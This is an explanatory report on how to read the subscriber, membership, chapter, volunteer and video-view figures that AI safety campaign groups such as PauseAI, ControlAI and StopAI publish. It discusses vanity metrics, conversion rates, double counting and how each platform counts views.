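# Audience, membership and volunteer numbers of AI safety campaign groups

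## The groups, the numbers they publish and what those numbers can mean

AI safety campaign groups campaign publicly to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. Their usual targets are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The groups believe such systems could escape control and cause human extinction. PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and StopAI, all founded in 2023 or later, are among the most visible. Like other pressure groups, they publish figures about their support, such as the number of newsletter subscribers, local chapters, video views, emails to lawmakers and people at a march. A donor or legislator gauging public support for the cause will usually start from these figures, but they can include as supporters both people who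 once watched a video and people who run a local group every week.

### The four groups

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025). It is now a federation, with an international body that coordinates national groups. These typically have their own legal entity and website, according to PauseAI, and volunteers run most of them. PauseAI wants a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. The fullest account of its strategy is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising essay by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. They argue that legislators who privately accept the case still do nothing because no voters press them to act. They report that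 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants a body of voters that politicians can "see and count", and it uses protests to show how large and serious that body is. The numbers relevant to this strategy are counts of people who act visibly, by marching, volunteering or writing to a representative.

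PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name but is a separate American nonprofit, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It demands a pause on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) until it is safe to proceed, and in a call for local group leaders it also asked for a global treaty and for federal and state safeguards. It trains volunteers to press their own members of Congress, so it publishes counts of local groups, meetings with lawmakers, and calls and emails. By early September 2026 PauseAI had openly broken with PauseAI US. In an email that a recipient posted under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI's chief executive withdrew endorsement from the American group's current leadership and objected to attacks on people's character. One commenter under the post had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they mistook the American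 leader's style for PauseAI's own, so the shared name may affect recruitment on both sides. Because the organisations are separate, their figures should not be added together, and a press figure for "PauseAI" may describe either one.

ControlAI also dates from 2023 and grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI and states on its US page that it does not support policies that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. Its staff brief lawmakers, and its online tools help citizens write to them. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its website, sets out three steps: inform millions of people, help tens of thousands contact their representatives, and brief hundreds of policymakers. The strategy depends most directly on how many lawmakers take a briefing and then back the campaign. Subscribers matter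 because they write to those lawmakers before or after the briefings. In 2025 Transformer distinguished ControlAI from other groups because it organised no demonstrations and worked directly with policymakers. ControlAI now also invites Americans to join local "Citizens Chapters", so chapter counts will become relevant to it.

StopAI (the group itself writes "Stop AI") is the most confrontational of the four. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal protests. In its own proposal, StopAI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation and calls for governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes its website as saying that non-violent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate".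 The most relevant figure for StopAI is therefore how many people are willing to risk arrest, and that number is small. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail after she and other members chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) presents her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Arrests and sentences have an advantage over every other figure in this field because police and courts record them.

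### The funnel

People usually become involved with a group in stages, which campaigners call a funnel because some people drop out at each one. The widest stage is exposure, such as seeing a news report, a sponsored video, or the blimp that ControlAI hired to fly over the AI Safety Summit in 2023. People can be exposed to a message without agreeing with it or even paying attention to it.

Some of those people follow an account or subscribe to a newsletter, which takes seconds and lets the group contact them again without paying for another advertisement. Fewer take a one-click action, such as signing a petition or sending a prepared email. PauseAI's chapters use a tool called Activoice, which lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute.

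Personal contact with a legislator, such as a letter in the supporter's own words, a telephone call or a meeting, takes more effort than a one-minute email. PauseAI US planned workshops on how to meet with Congress for its April 2026 conference in Washington, after which participants would visit the offices of their own representative and senators. Both the email and the office visit are constituent contact if the legislator represents the person making it. A single total of "contacts" can include acts that differ in effort by a factor of several hundred.

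Attending a march or a local meeting takes an evening or a day. Some people will march before they subscribe, since PauseAI's *Theory of Change* recommends protests partly as a way to recruit new members.

The next category is regular volunteers, whose number depends a good deal on when an organisation counts them. After a person signs up with PauseAI, someone from an onboarding team invites them to a one-to-one call, where they hear how they could act within an existing local group, start a new one, or join an international team. An organisation could truthfully count volunteers at the sign-up, at the call, or a month after the first completed task, and get three quite different totals. Da Rui and Fournes give the monthly number of people who apply to volunteer, which is the earliest of these counts and the largest.

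The smallest group is people who lead others. PauseAI US asks its local group leaders for five to ten hours a week. PauseAI bases much of its growth plan on such leaders, reasoning that an organiser who trains other organisers multiplies what a small paid staff can do.

The first two of ControlAI's three steps form a funnel, in which some of the people it informs go on to contact a representative. Taken literally, "millions" informed and "tens of thousands" helped to write would put that share between about one person in 450 (20,000 out of nine million) and one in 22 (90,000 out of two million). That range is far too wide to judge a campaign by. The third step, briefing policymakers, is not part of the funnel, because staff approach policymakers directly instead of drawing them from the video audience.

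### Vanity metrics and conversion measures

People who distrust large totals call them "vanity metrics", a term from start-up companies. In 2009 the entrepreneur Eric Ries wrote in *Vanity Metrics vs. Actionable Metrics* that such numbers "might make you feel good" but give no guidance on what to do next. His stock example was the number of "hits" on a website. An owner who sees 10,000 hits still does not know which past decision brought those visitors, or which decision to take now. Campaigners later adopted the term. MobLab, a training and research network for campaigners, drew on it in its work on measuring people power, and David Karpf's *Analytic Activism* (2016) examined how advocacy organisations use such data.

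"Vanity metric" means something slightly different when applied to campaigns. Ries wanted numbers that would help a manager make decisions, whereas an observer of a campaign mostly wants to know what its supporters are doing. For a campaign, a vanity metric is a count that can grow without any change in what people do for the cause. The usual example is total followers. An even clearer example is the combined subscriber count of every channel that has run a group's video, since those people subscribed to the channels rather than to the group.

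A conversion measure is the share or number of people who move from one step to a more demanding one, for instance from subscribing to writing to a legislator. Ries explained how to measure this correctly using index cards. Each day, you write the date and the number of people who registered on a card. When one of them later buys something, you add a tally mark to the card for the day they registered, not the day they bought. Each card then shows how many purchases came from one day's intake, or cohort. At the 1% rate Ries gave as typical for a website, 1,000 registrations lead to about ten purchases. A campaign group could track subscribers and letters to Parliament the same way. Local organisers may already think in these terms, since PauseAI suggests that local groups set goals such as a team of 10 volunteers or 50 letters to congressional offices, both of which come well after the first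 step.

The cards also help prevent a mistake that Ries had seen in many companies, where people credit whatever they were working on when a total rises and blame someone else when it falls. AI campaigners can easily make this mistake, because a frightening news story about AI may well bring in subscribers even if the group did nothing that week.

Groups also define "member" differently. PauseAI requires every member to sign a code of conduct, and its French chapter also counts people who pay. Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell in *Memo* in November 2026. It would admit anyone who endorses a statement about the danger of AI. From here on, "active member" means someone who has taken a defined action within a stated period, such as attending a meeting in the past 90 days. Someone who signed up two years ago and has done nothing since is a member under some of these definitions,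 but not an active member.

### Five things to ask of a figure

Comparing two figures requires knowing what each one counts, what period it covers, whether duplicates have been removed, what total it is drawn from, and who checked it.

Differences in units make these figures hard to interpret. On its page about its American work, ControlAI says in one place that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff, and in another that it has given more than 100 briefings. The first figure counts people and the second counts meetings. Both may be true, but an office that took four meetings would add four to the second total and perhaps one to the first. The figures also combine elected members with their staff.

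ControlAI is clearer about the period, since it counts its briefings from mid-2025. But a cumulative total cannot fall, even when activity does. Measuring growth or decline requires counts for equal periods, such as quarters.

A count of actions can be mistaken for a count of people, even though one person may act many times. Ries wrote of web traffic in Startup Lessons Learned's *Why vanity metrics are dangerous* (2009) that one hit each from a million people is very different from a million hits by one person. The same is true of emails to legislators. Adding up followers across platforms can also count people more than once, since one enthusiast may follow a group on five of them.

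Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of people a group asked to write. Fifty letters would be remarkable from a local group of 60, but from a mailing list of 100,000 they would suggest that almost nobody read the request. The right denominator depends on the question. For a legislator, it may be the number of voters in the district, which can't be worked out from the group's own list.

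Finally, the numbers need checking, because most figures in this field are self-reported by the groups that benefit from them. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a November 2026 roundup of grassroots organisations, Gates (2026) warns that the organisations wrote most of the summaries themselves and that the claims "have not been independently verified". A self-reported figure may still be accurate, but Ries, on Startup Lessons Learned (2010), wanted every metric to be auditable, which he explained elsewhere as being able to trace a report back to the individual people behind it. A campaign group cannot simply publish its supporters' names, but it could let an outsider draw a confidential sample and count how many are real and distinct people.

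### A list that doubles while activity falls

In an invented example, a group starts the year with 10,000 subscribers. It defines an active member as anyone who has written to a legislator, attended an event or volunteered in the past 90 days, and 600 people qualify. During the year it sponsors several popular videos. About 11,000 people subscribe and 1,000 unsubscribe.

| | Start of year | End of year |
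|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Active members | 600 | 480 |
| Active members as a share of subscribers | 6% | 2.4% |
| Messages to legislators, past 90 days | 1,800 | 2,400 |

The group can truthfully announce that its list has doubled and that messages are up by a third, even though the number of people taking any action has dropped by a fifth. Messages rose only because each active member now sends an average of five, up from three.

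The 480 come from different places. Of the original 600, only 330 are still active, which is a retention of 55%. Another 40 are old subscribers who had been idle and became active. The remaining 110 are new, a conversion rate of 1% from the 11,000 who joined. In general:

active at the end = (retention × active at the start) + old subscribers who became active + (conversion rate × new subscribers)

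The videos did bring in active people, so it would be unfair to call them a failure. The loss was among earlier supporters, and the total hides it. To finish the year level at 600, the group would have needed 230 active newcomers, which at 1% means 23,000 new subscribers, more than twice what it got. Alternatively, it could have kept 75% of its original active members and needed no extra subscribers. Someone who sees only the length of the list can't see this, and would probably recommend more videos.

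### The case for counting audiences

Audience figures are still useful. People have to hear of a danger before they write to a legislator about it, and if only one subscriber in a hundred writes, a group that wants 1,000 writers needs about 100,000 subscribers. A small audience produces few writers even at a high conversion rate. In *Beware of vanity metrics*, Ries (2010) granted that showing off impressive totals, or "success theater", is occasionally useful for publicity, and thought it lethal only once a company starts to base decisions on them.

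Reach can also be an aim in itself. ControlAI says that much of its approach is to build common knowledge of the extinction risk, so that people know that other people know about it. Worried people tend to keep quiet if they believe nobody else is worried, and seeing the same warning everywhere may change that. Members of Grace's Firebell are meant to spread the word and find more members, so growth in membership is the group's purpose.

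How far this goes depends on what the public lacks. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If so, another million views might make the subject feel more urgent, or might only reach people who already agree and will go on doing nothing. The view count would be the same in both cases. (Whether broad reach or slow, deep organising builds more power is a long-running dispute among campaigners.)

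The best argument for a large audience, to my mind the one hardest to dismiss, concerns emergencies.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a sudden event can open a brief window for political change, and that the capacity to use it has to exist beforehand. A mailing list built in quiet years can carry a request to every subscriber within an hour, but its length doesn't show how many would respond. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos, and da Rui and Fournes's evidence is that numerous volunteers found the broadcast useful. A count of the recipients who acted within a week would be a better guide to how many would respond in the next emergency. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI had no way of tracking participation until its first Activoice campaign.

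## What the groups say about their own size: mailing lists, members and chapters

Of the four groups, ControlAI has the largest published figure, a mailing list of more than 200,000 addresses. PauseAI's figures are far smaller, but some are counts of people who have paid money or offered their time. Nearly all these numbers come from people with a stake in the group, often in an appeal for donations. The ControlAI figure, for instance, appears in a May 2026 assessment by lgonza, a pseudonymous forum writer, and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They disclose these ties, and also that they got some of their data from ControlAI's staff and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

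*One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) reviews the growth of PauseAI's British chapter, which Miller leads. Humans in Control, an American group started in January 2026, described its progress when it announced a new director that August. The only headcount for StopAI is in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), by a Fortune reporter.

| Group | Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
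| PauseAI | 2,000+ | undated, probably before mid-2026 | members of its Discord server | PauseAI |
| PauseAI | 100+ | undated, probably before mid-2026 | volunteers | PauseAI |
| PauseAI | about 200 a month | about June 2026 | people applying to volunteer | da Rui and Fournes |
| PauseAI | 15+ | about June 2026 | national groups | da Rui and Fournes |
| PauseAI France | 100+ | about June 2026 | paying members | da Rui and Fournes |
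| PauseAI France | 10 | December 2025 to about June 2026 | new local groups | da Rui and Fournes |
| PauseAI UK | no total | June 2026 | members, who "register every day" | Miller |
| PauseAI US | 50+, in 25 states | undated | local groups founded | PauseAI US |
| ControlAI | 200,000+ | May 2026 | mailing list, about a quarter of it in the UK | lgonza |
| Humans in Control | no total | August 2026 or soon after | volunteer teams | Humans in Control |
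| StopAI | 5 | April 2026 | co-leaders | Goldman |

All of PauseAI's figures that have a date are from before September 2026, when it openly broke with PauseAI US, so they cannot show whether either organisation lost supporters because of the break.

### Discord accounts and volunteers

PauseAI started in 2023 on the chat service Discord, where anyone can open a free account and join a group's "server", a set of discussion channels. PauseAI's roadmap page has a list of achievements, to which it moves targets once it has met them, and 2,000 server members is the first item. The figure therefore seems to be a milestone that the server passed at some point, which PauseAI would not have to revise if people left or more joined. The page still lists hiring an organising director as a plan, but da Rui and Fournes mention one already at work, so the count is probably older than June 2026.

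The same list gives 100 volunteers. If the two figures date from the same month, the server had about twenty accounts for every volunteer. PauseAI does not define "volunteer", and some volunteers may never have used Discord, so the ratio only roughly indicates what share of accounts belonged to people who did any work.

An account on a group's server can reflect little involvement. In April 2026, police suspected a 20-year-old man who had an account on PauseAI's server of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman reported that, according to PauseAI, the man had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had also introduced himself on StopAI's public forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, added that he had gone no further in PauseAI's onboarding and held no official role.

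The denials seem fair, but the same standard should apply to everyone else on the server. If someone who spent two years there and posted 34 messages is not a member of PauseAI, then 2,000 accounts do not amount to 2,000 members, and some of those accounts have presumably never posted. Groups have good reason to define membership narrowly when they are under suspicion and broadly when they are appealing for donations, so it would be better to fix the definition before either situation arises.

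Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI has moved its decision making out of "a sprawling Discord server" and into a shared workspace of documents. Activity on Discord could therefore fall even while the organisation grew.

Da Rui and Fournes give a newer figure of around 200 people a month applying to volunteer with PauseAI. At that rate, two weeks of applications equal the roadmap's entire count of volunteers, and a year would bring 2,400 applicants. If a tenth of them were still active at the end of the year, PauseAI would have gained 240 volunteers, and if half were, 1,200. Da Rui and Fournes publish nothing that would show how many stay active. They do say that newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, though some chapters have room. Some willing people may therefore give up while they wait for someone to call them, and more publicity would not help with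 that. Elsewhere in the essay, they describe a community of "thousands of supporters and volunteers", but outsiders cannot tell how many of these are volunteers.

People who join may also want different things. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated, in a comment under the essay, that about half of the people who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. This is one organiser's impression of one chapter, which a co-founder described as relatively small. PauseAI presents its supporters to politicians as a constituency that cares about catastrophe. If the Australian estimate held elsewhere, many of those supporters would have joined for other reasons, though they might still support a pause.

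### Paying members and subscribers

PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members. This is probably the most informative count of people that the federation publishes, and the smallest apart from the roadmap's count of volunteers.

A free email subscription continues until the subscriber cancels it, so a mailing list includes people who lost interest long ago. If membership requires a recurring fee, people who lose interest and don't renew drop out of the count automatically. Each payment also leaves a bank record that an accountant could compare with the membership roll. Da Rui and Fournes do not say how much the French fee is or how often members pay it. If members paid only once, on joining, the count would still include those who had since lost interest.

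Most subscribers also never become paying members. If 1% did, a group would need 10,000 subscribers to match PauseAI France's current membership.

France's National Assembly has 577 seats, so with a hundred paying members, the chapter probably has none in most constituencies. It launched ten local groups between December 2025 and about June 2026, in addition to its older ones. Even if all hundred paying members belonged to the ten new groups, each group would average only ten. The chapter's local groups must therefore be small, or consist largely of people who do not pay.

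Counting only people who pay could miss active participants, such as a student who volunteers ten hours a week but gives no money, and include people who pay by automatic transfer and never come to a meeting. A fee also puts off people on low incomes, so a group that introduced one might lose members without any loss of activity.

In Britain, "member" means someone who has registered, which is closer to subscribing than to paying, so British and French member counts can't meaningfully be added together. Miller writes that new members register every day, which taken literally means at least 365 a year. Miller also describes a future scenario with 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers, 20 in each member of Parliament's constituency, although 20 in each of the 650 constituencies would come to 13,000. A press article or a donor's notes could easily misreport the 10,000 as PauseAI UK's present size.

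Pull The Plug, a newer British group that co-organised a London march with PauseAI, probably uses "member" in something like the French sense. Its fundraiser lists memberships among its sources of money in *About Us*, alongside foundations and individual donations. The group campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI that can make binding decisions, and its members have not signed up for a pause.

### What counts as a chapter

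PauseAI publishes a seven-step guide to setting up a national group. The founder first opens a project channel on Discord and contacts PauseAI's oversight team, which provides an email address in the country's name. The founder then creates a logo, a flyer and perhaps a website, followed by a group chat and social media accounts. The sixth step is recruiting people and the seventh is organising activities. The guide includes no minimum membership, so a national group could have its own email address, logo and accounts on several platforms while it still consisted of one person.

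Miller recalls running PauseAI's British chapter largely alone until about mid-2025. Yet that August the chapter published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by more than 60 British politicians, and in November Transformer named it as one of the two most prominent groups in PauseAI's network. A very small chapter can accomplish a good deal, so the number of chapters is a poor guide to what a federation can do and may understate it as well as overstate it.

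Joint activity is better evidence than a list of chapters. Da Rui and Fournes report that twelve PauseAI chapters took part in a coordinated campaign around an AI summit in India in early 2026. A few months later they counted more than fifteen national groups, so most of the groups on the list were able to act at the same time. A quarterly count of chapters that took part in a campaign or other activity would be more useful than the number of countries with a chapter.

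Local groups are harder to count because they close more easily. Da Rui and Fournes say that in the early stages, PauseAI's chapters and local groups sometimes ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, reports that it has "founded over 50 local groups across 25 states", a total that may include groups that have since closed. Its donation page doesn't give the number of groups that have met recently, though PauseAI US may be better at keeping groups going than PauseAI was.

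PauseAI US may have difficulty producing that number. In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's essay, its development director said it had three staff, or about seventeen local groups per employee, on top of their other work. The group also lacked software for tracking what supporters do. When it tried to raise $10,000 for a proper system, it said it was recording calls to legislators through a Google form and that calls could "easily go untracked". In mid-2026, PauseAI was also still setting up a professional database of contacts, although its roadmap had already ticked off a system for tracking outreach. These gaps help explain why so many of the published figures are round numbers followed by a plus sign.

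PauseAI Germany's procedure for setting up local groups could yield a better count. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups travels to a new city and helps run the first event. The new group then joins a monthly call and is added to a table of performance indicators, and the national chapter keeps the group going if its leader has to leave. Anyone with access to the call's attendance record could count how many German groups were active last month and how many of last year's groups were still active.

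### ControlAI's mailing list

lgonza puts ControlAI's mailing list at over 200,000, with about 25% of it in the UK and the rest in the United States. That would be roughly 50,000 British addresses and 150,000 American ones. The split leaves nobody for the rest of the world, although ControlAI offers its tools for contacting politicians to people anywhere and also briefs lawmakers in Canada and Germany. It is presumably a rounded estimate.

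If ControlAI's 50,000 British subscribers were spread evenly, each of the 650 members of Parliament would have about 77 in their constituency, or about one voter in a thousand. Each seat in the House of Representatives, with around 760,000 residents, would have about 345 American subscribers. The real distribution is probably uneven. Miller writes that PauseAI has more members in London than in any other city, and if ControlAI's subscribers cluster in the same way, many legislators will have far fewer than the average. For an ordinary member of Parliament to face Miller's 20 committed volunteers, about a quarter of the 77 subscribers would have to be willing to come to a constituency meeting.

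Zero Hour, an older British campaign that wants Parliament to pass a Climate and Nature Bill, had 75,523 registered supporters after about five and a half years, according to lgonza. ControlAI's British mailing list is about two-thirds that size, and its parliamentary campaign began only in December 2024, when its subject had almost no public profile. That is fast growth, though registering as a Zero Hour supporter may require more than joining a mailing list.

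ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth, whose Big Ask campaign, launched in 2005, mobilised around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament about climate change. ControlAI's whole list is about that long, but everyone in the Big Ask figure had already written a letter. Greenpeace, in a campaign that began in 2023, collected 223,737 pledges from voters and trained 2,500 volunteers, about one for every 90 pledges. A figure of 200,000 could therefore refer to addresses, pledges or letter writers, which would have very different effects on a legislator.

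One reason to be cautious about the size of campaign lists is that groups commonly add people who use an online tool, for example to send a prepared email after an alarming news story. If ControlAI does this, a busy fortnight could add thousands of people who acted once and have ignored every message since. They stay on the list until they unsubscribe or their addresses stop working. lgonza's assessment does not give the number who joined in any one month or the number who left.

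The usual remedy is to count only subscribers who have responded recently. Link clicks are a better measure than opened emails, because some mail programs load images automatically, which registers an email as opened even if nobody has read it. A count of people who clicked or wrote within the past 90 days would come close to the number of active members.

ControlAI also publishes a newsletter on Substack, which keeps its own subscriber count, and this may differ from the size of the mailing list. Someone who used ControlAI's tool to email a senator may never have asked for the newsletter, while a Substack reader may have subscribed on another writer's recommendation without visiting ControlAI's website. Organisations can also copy one list into the other, in which case most people would be on both. Without knowing how much the lists overlap, a reader can't add the two counts to get a total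 or assume that a difference between them is a mistake.

### Newer groups and the November roundup

Humans in Control's announcement gives no figures for members, subscribers or chapters. The group uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams. It hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. By August 2026 it had begun forming teams and had run presentations in several states. The group takes this as a sign that people are willing to take part, but it thought it was too early to judge what it considers more important, which is whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility, and lead teams that can continue without close direction from staff.

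These tests are stricter than those any other group in the table sets for itself, but they would have been more useful with a baseline. If Humans in Control had published how many team leaders it had in August 2026, anyone could ask in 2028 how many of them were still leading a team. Without that number, outsiders will have to rely on the group's own account of its progress.

Team Human, a pledge campaign calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements, states at the top of its front page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, that creators "with 300M+ subscribers" lead the movement. This is a vanity metric, since the number would be the same if nobody had signed the pledge. The signatures should be more useful than most list entries because each signer gives a name, an email address and a postal code, which the campaign uses to send the signature to the signer's representative.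 The campaign could therefore remove duplicates and report how many people had signed in each district, which would matter to legislators.

Firebell, the membership group that Grace proposed in November 2026, was still at the stage of asking readers whether they would join. Grace was considering leaderboards showing who had recruited the most members. These might well spread the word faster, but they would also encourage people to sign up obliging friends and relatives, which would make the membership count a poor measure of how many people think AI is an emergency.

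The roundup of grassroots organisations that Gates published on 25 November 2026 is a convenient guide to which groups were seeking money and volunteers at that date. Gates founded Humans in Control and worked full-time in grassroots advocacy before handing over the leadership in August, and so is not a detached observer. A second, anonymous author helped assemble the information. Gates considers grassroots groups badly underfunded and writes that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months, and the title is an appeal for funding and volunteers. The groups wrote most of the summaries themselves and were therefore addressing possible donors.

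This is a good reason to write a roundup, and Gates is open about the lack of checking and says that including a group does not mean endorsing it. But others may mistake repetition of a figure for confirmation. A group might put a figure on its website, repeat it in its roundup entry and give it to a reporter. The figure then appears in three places but rests on one person's count, so these appearances don't support each other unless someone has counted again.

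### StopAI

Less information is available about the size of StopAI than about the other three groups. Neither Goldman's article nor Transformer's guide gives its number of members, subscribers or chapters. Goldman quotes Valerie Sizemore as one of five co-leaders, but the number of leaders isn't enough to estimate how many followers the group has. The article describes a group that mainly protests outside AI companies in San Francisco. StopAI says that it removed both of its founders in 2025, so the group has outlasted them.

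StopAI's court cases give a little more evidence of its size. Police arrested three StopAI protesters, including the co-founder Guido Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. Reichstadter went to jail that December, accused of breaking a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI's premises. Adding up arrests would count him twice, and he may no longer have belonged to StopAI by then, because it removed him at some point that year. It is better to count each defendant once, including the retired teacher who went to jail in August 2026. This gives a minimum for the number of people who have risked arrest on StopAI's behalf, but leaves out supporters who march and stay within the law.

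Press coverage can have the opposite effect and make a small group look large. In one of the best-known scenes in StopAI's history, someone walked onto a stage in San Francisco in late 2025 and served Sam Altman with a subpoena. According to Transformer, that person came from the public defender's office and wanted Altman to testify at the protesters' trial. A reader estimating StopAI's size from the headlines might have counted this person as another activist.

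### One person on several lists

The same person can appear in several groups' figures. PauseAI and PauseAI US run separate Discord servers and newsletters, and an American who cares about AI safety might well join both servers, subscribe to ControlAI and sign Team Human's pledge. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home had accounts with both PauseAI and StopAI. Some of ControlAI's staff are also members of Torchbearer Community.

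The number of different people on two lists must lie within certain limits:

larger list ≤ number of different people ≤ sum of both lists

At their published minimums, PauseAI's Discord server and ControlAI's mailing list together include between 200,000 and 202,000 different people, depending on how many belong to both, so the overlap hardly matters. Two groups with 10,000 subscribers each could have anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 different subscribers between them.

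Double counting is probably worst among volunteers, because they are more likely than casual subscribers to have joined another group. Two groups that each report 100 volunteers in the same city might have only 120 different people between them. A donor reading both groups' funding appeals would not notice the overlap, although a legislator who met both delegations would.

Groups could measure the overlap between their mailing lists without showing each other their supporters' names. Each group would use the same secret key to scramble the email addresses on its list into codes, and a third party without the key would count the codes that appeared on both lists. The count would be a minimum because many people use one address for newsletters and another for everything else.

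## Video views, followers and paid reach: what the platforms record

YouTube counts a video's views itself, so the group that paid for the video cannot inflate the figure simply by announcing a larger one, as it could with the size of its mailing list. But depending on the platform, a view can mean that someone watched for twenty minutes or only for a moment before swiping to the next clip.

### How each platform counts

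In 2025 the platforms' help pages described these rules:

| Where | What adds one view |
|---|---|
| YouTube, ordinary videos | someone chooses to play the video (YouTube filters out automated plays but publishes no minimum watching time) |
| YouTube, skippable ads | someone watches 30 seconds, or the whole ad if it is shorter, or clicks on it |
| YouTube Shorts | the clip starts or restarts (since March 2025) |
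| TikTok | the clip starts or restarts |
| Instagram reels | the clip starts or restarts |
| X, videos | at least half of the picture is on screen for two seconds |

View counts depend heavily on how much of a video someone must watch to be counted. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, posted the statistics for his most popular TikTok clip on the Effective Altruism Forum. It had 1.4 million views, but only 18% of viewers were still watching at the halfway point. If TikTok counted only those people, the clip would have had about 250,000 views. About 11,000 people then followed the account, fewer than one for every hundred views.

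Reach and impressions are just as hard to compare. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates reach as the number of accounts that saw an item at least once. YouTube counts an impression when a video's thumbnail, the still picture that advertises it, is on screen for more than a second, so one person can generate dozens in an evening without playing anything. Outsiders usually see only a YouTube video's views, while the channel's owner can also see watching time, viewers' countries and an estimate of how many different people watched.

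A follower or subscriber is an account that once pressed a button. None of the platforms requires it to have watched anything since.

Views on different platforms, like followers and mailing lists, cannot be added together to get the size of an audience. A group that posts one clip on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube Shorts and gets 100,000 views on each can truthfully report 300,000 plays. But some of those plays will be the clip looping for the same viewer, and the platforms do not match their users with one another's, so nobody can work out how many people watched.

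YouTube also includes qualifying ad views in a video's public total. Trazzi suggested that outsiders compare likes with views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a like rate of 0.25%, which Trazzi estimates is 20 to 40 times too low for a video without paid promotion. A low like rate is a useful warning sign, but outsiders can't tell from it how many of the views someone paid for.

### ControlAI's fourteen videos

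In a March 2026 summary of ControlAI's results, its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), lists 14 videos, dated December 2024 to January 2026, made with content creators "totaling 20+ million subscribers". Like Team Human's "300M+", this is a combined subscriber count, so it measures the possible audience rather than how many people watched.

The combined subscriber count of the channels a group sponsors depends heavily on the largest channel. Veritasium, a science channel whose hosts AI safety groups have approached, has more than 20 million subscribers. A group that sponsored one video there and thirteen on tiny channels could publish almost the same total as a group that sponsored fourteen videos on mid-sized channels.

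A video can get more views than its channel has subscribers, because YouTube also recommends videos to people who don't subscribe. Drew Spartz's AI safety channel, Species, has a little over 300,000 subscribers, but one of its videos reached 10 million views. The combined subscriber count is best understood as a rough guide to how well known the creators are.

*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), published in The Washington Post that April and republished under this title by The Philadelphia Inquirer, covers ControlAI's work with creators and gives view counts for some of the videos. One paid collaboration from 2025 had 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. SciShow has around eight million subscribers, so even if every view had come from a different subscriber, more than three-quarters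 of subscribers would not have watched the episode.

A third video, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* by the channel Siliconversations, had a much smaller audience. It showed viewers how to email their representatives, and Trazzi reported that it had led to about 2,000 emails when it had about 80,000 views. Trazzi also reported that a film ControlAI made with the animation channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views by September 2025. This may be the same collaboration that had reached 1.6 million views by April 2026, so adding the two figures could count the same views twice.

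The three videos have roughly 3.5 million views in total, and the full set must have more if all three are among the fourteen. That is a substantial audience for a group with fewer than fifteen staff. It makes ControlAI's claim to inform millions of people plausible, if most views came from different people who watched long enough to learn something. The public view counts don't show whether either condition holds. ControlAI could improve on the subscriber total by listing the fourteen titles with each one's views after 30 days, which anyone could compare with YouTube.

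The Post also found that the videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The collaboration with 1.6 million views drew about 200 times as many. ControlAI has evidently chosen to reach other channels' audiences instead of building its own on YouTube, so the low figure for its channel is a poor measure of its total reach. But ControlAI has to persuade those viewers to join its mailing list, or arrange another video, to reach them again.

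### Paying creators

ControlAI is one of several organisations that pay for such videos. The head of communications at the Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, told the Post that it had funded 30 projects since starting a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The accelerator's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks in early 2026, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

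That condition covers videos about jobs and workplace automation as well as extinction. According to the Post, videos backed by safety groups do not always mention the direst forecasts, and some only explain how quickly AI is improving. A person can therefore watch a sponsored video without hearing the sponsor's main message.

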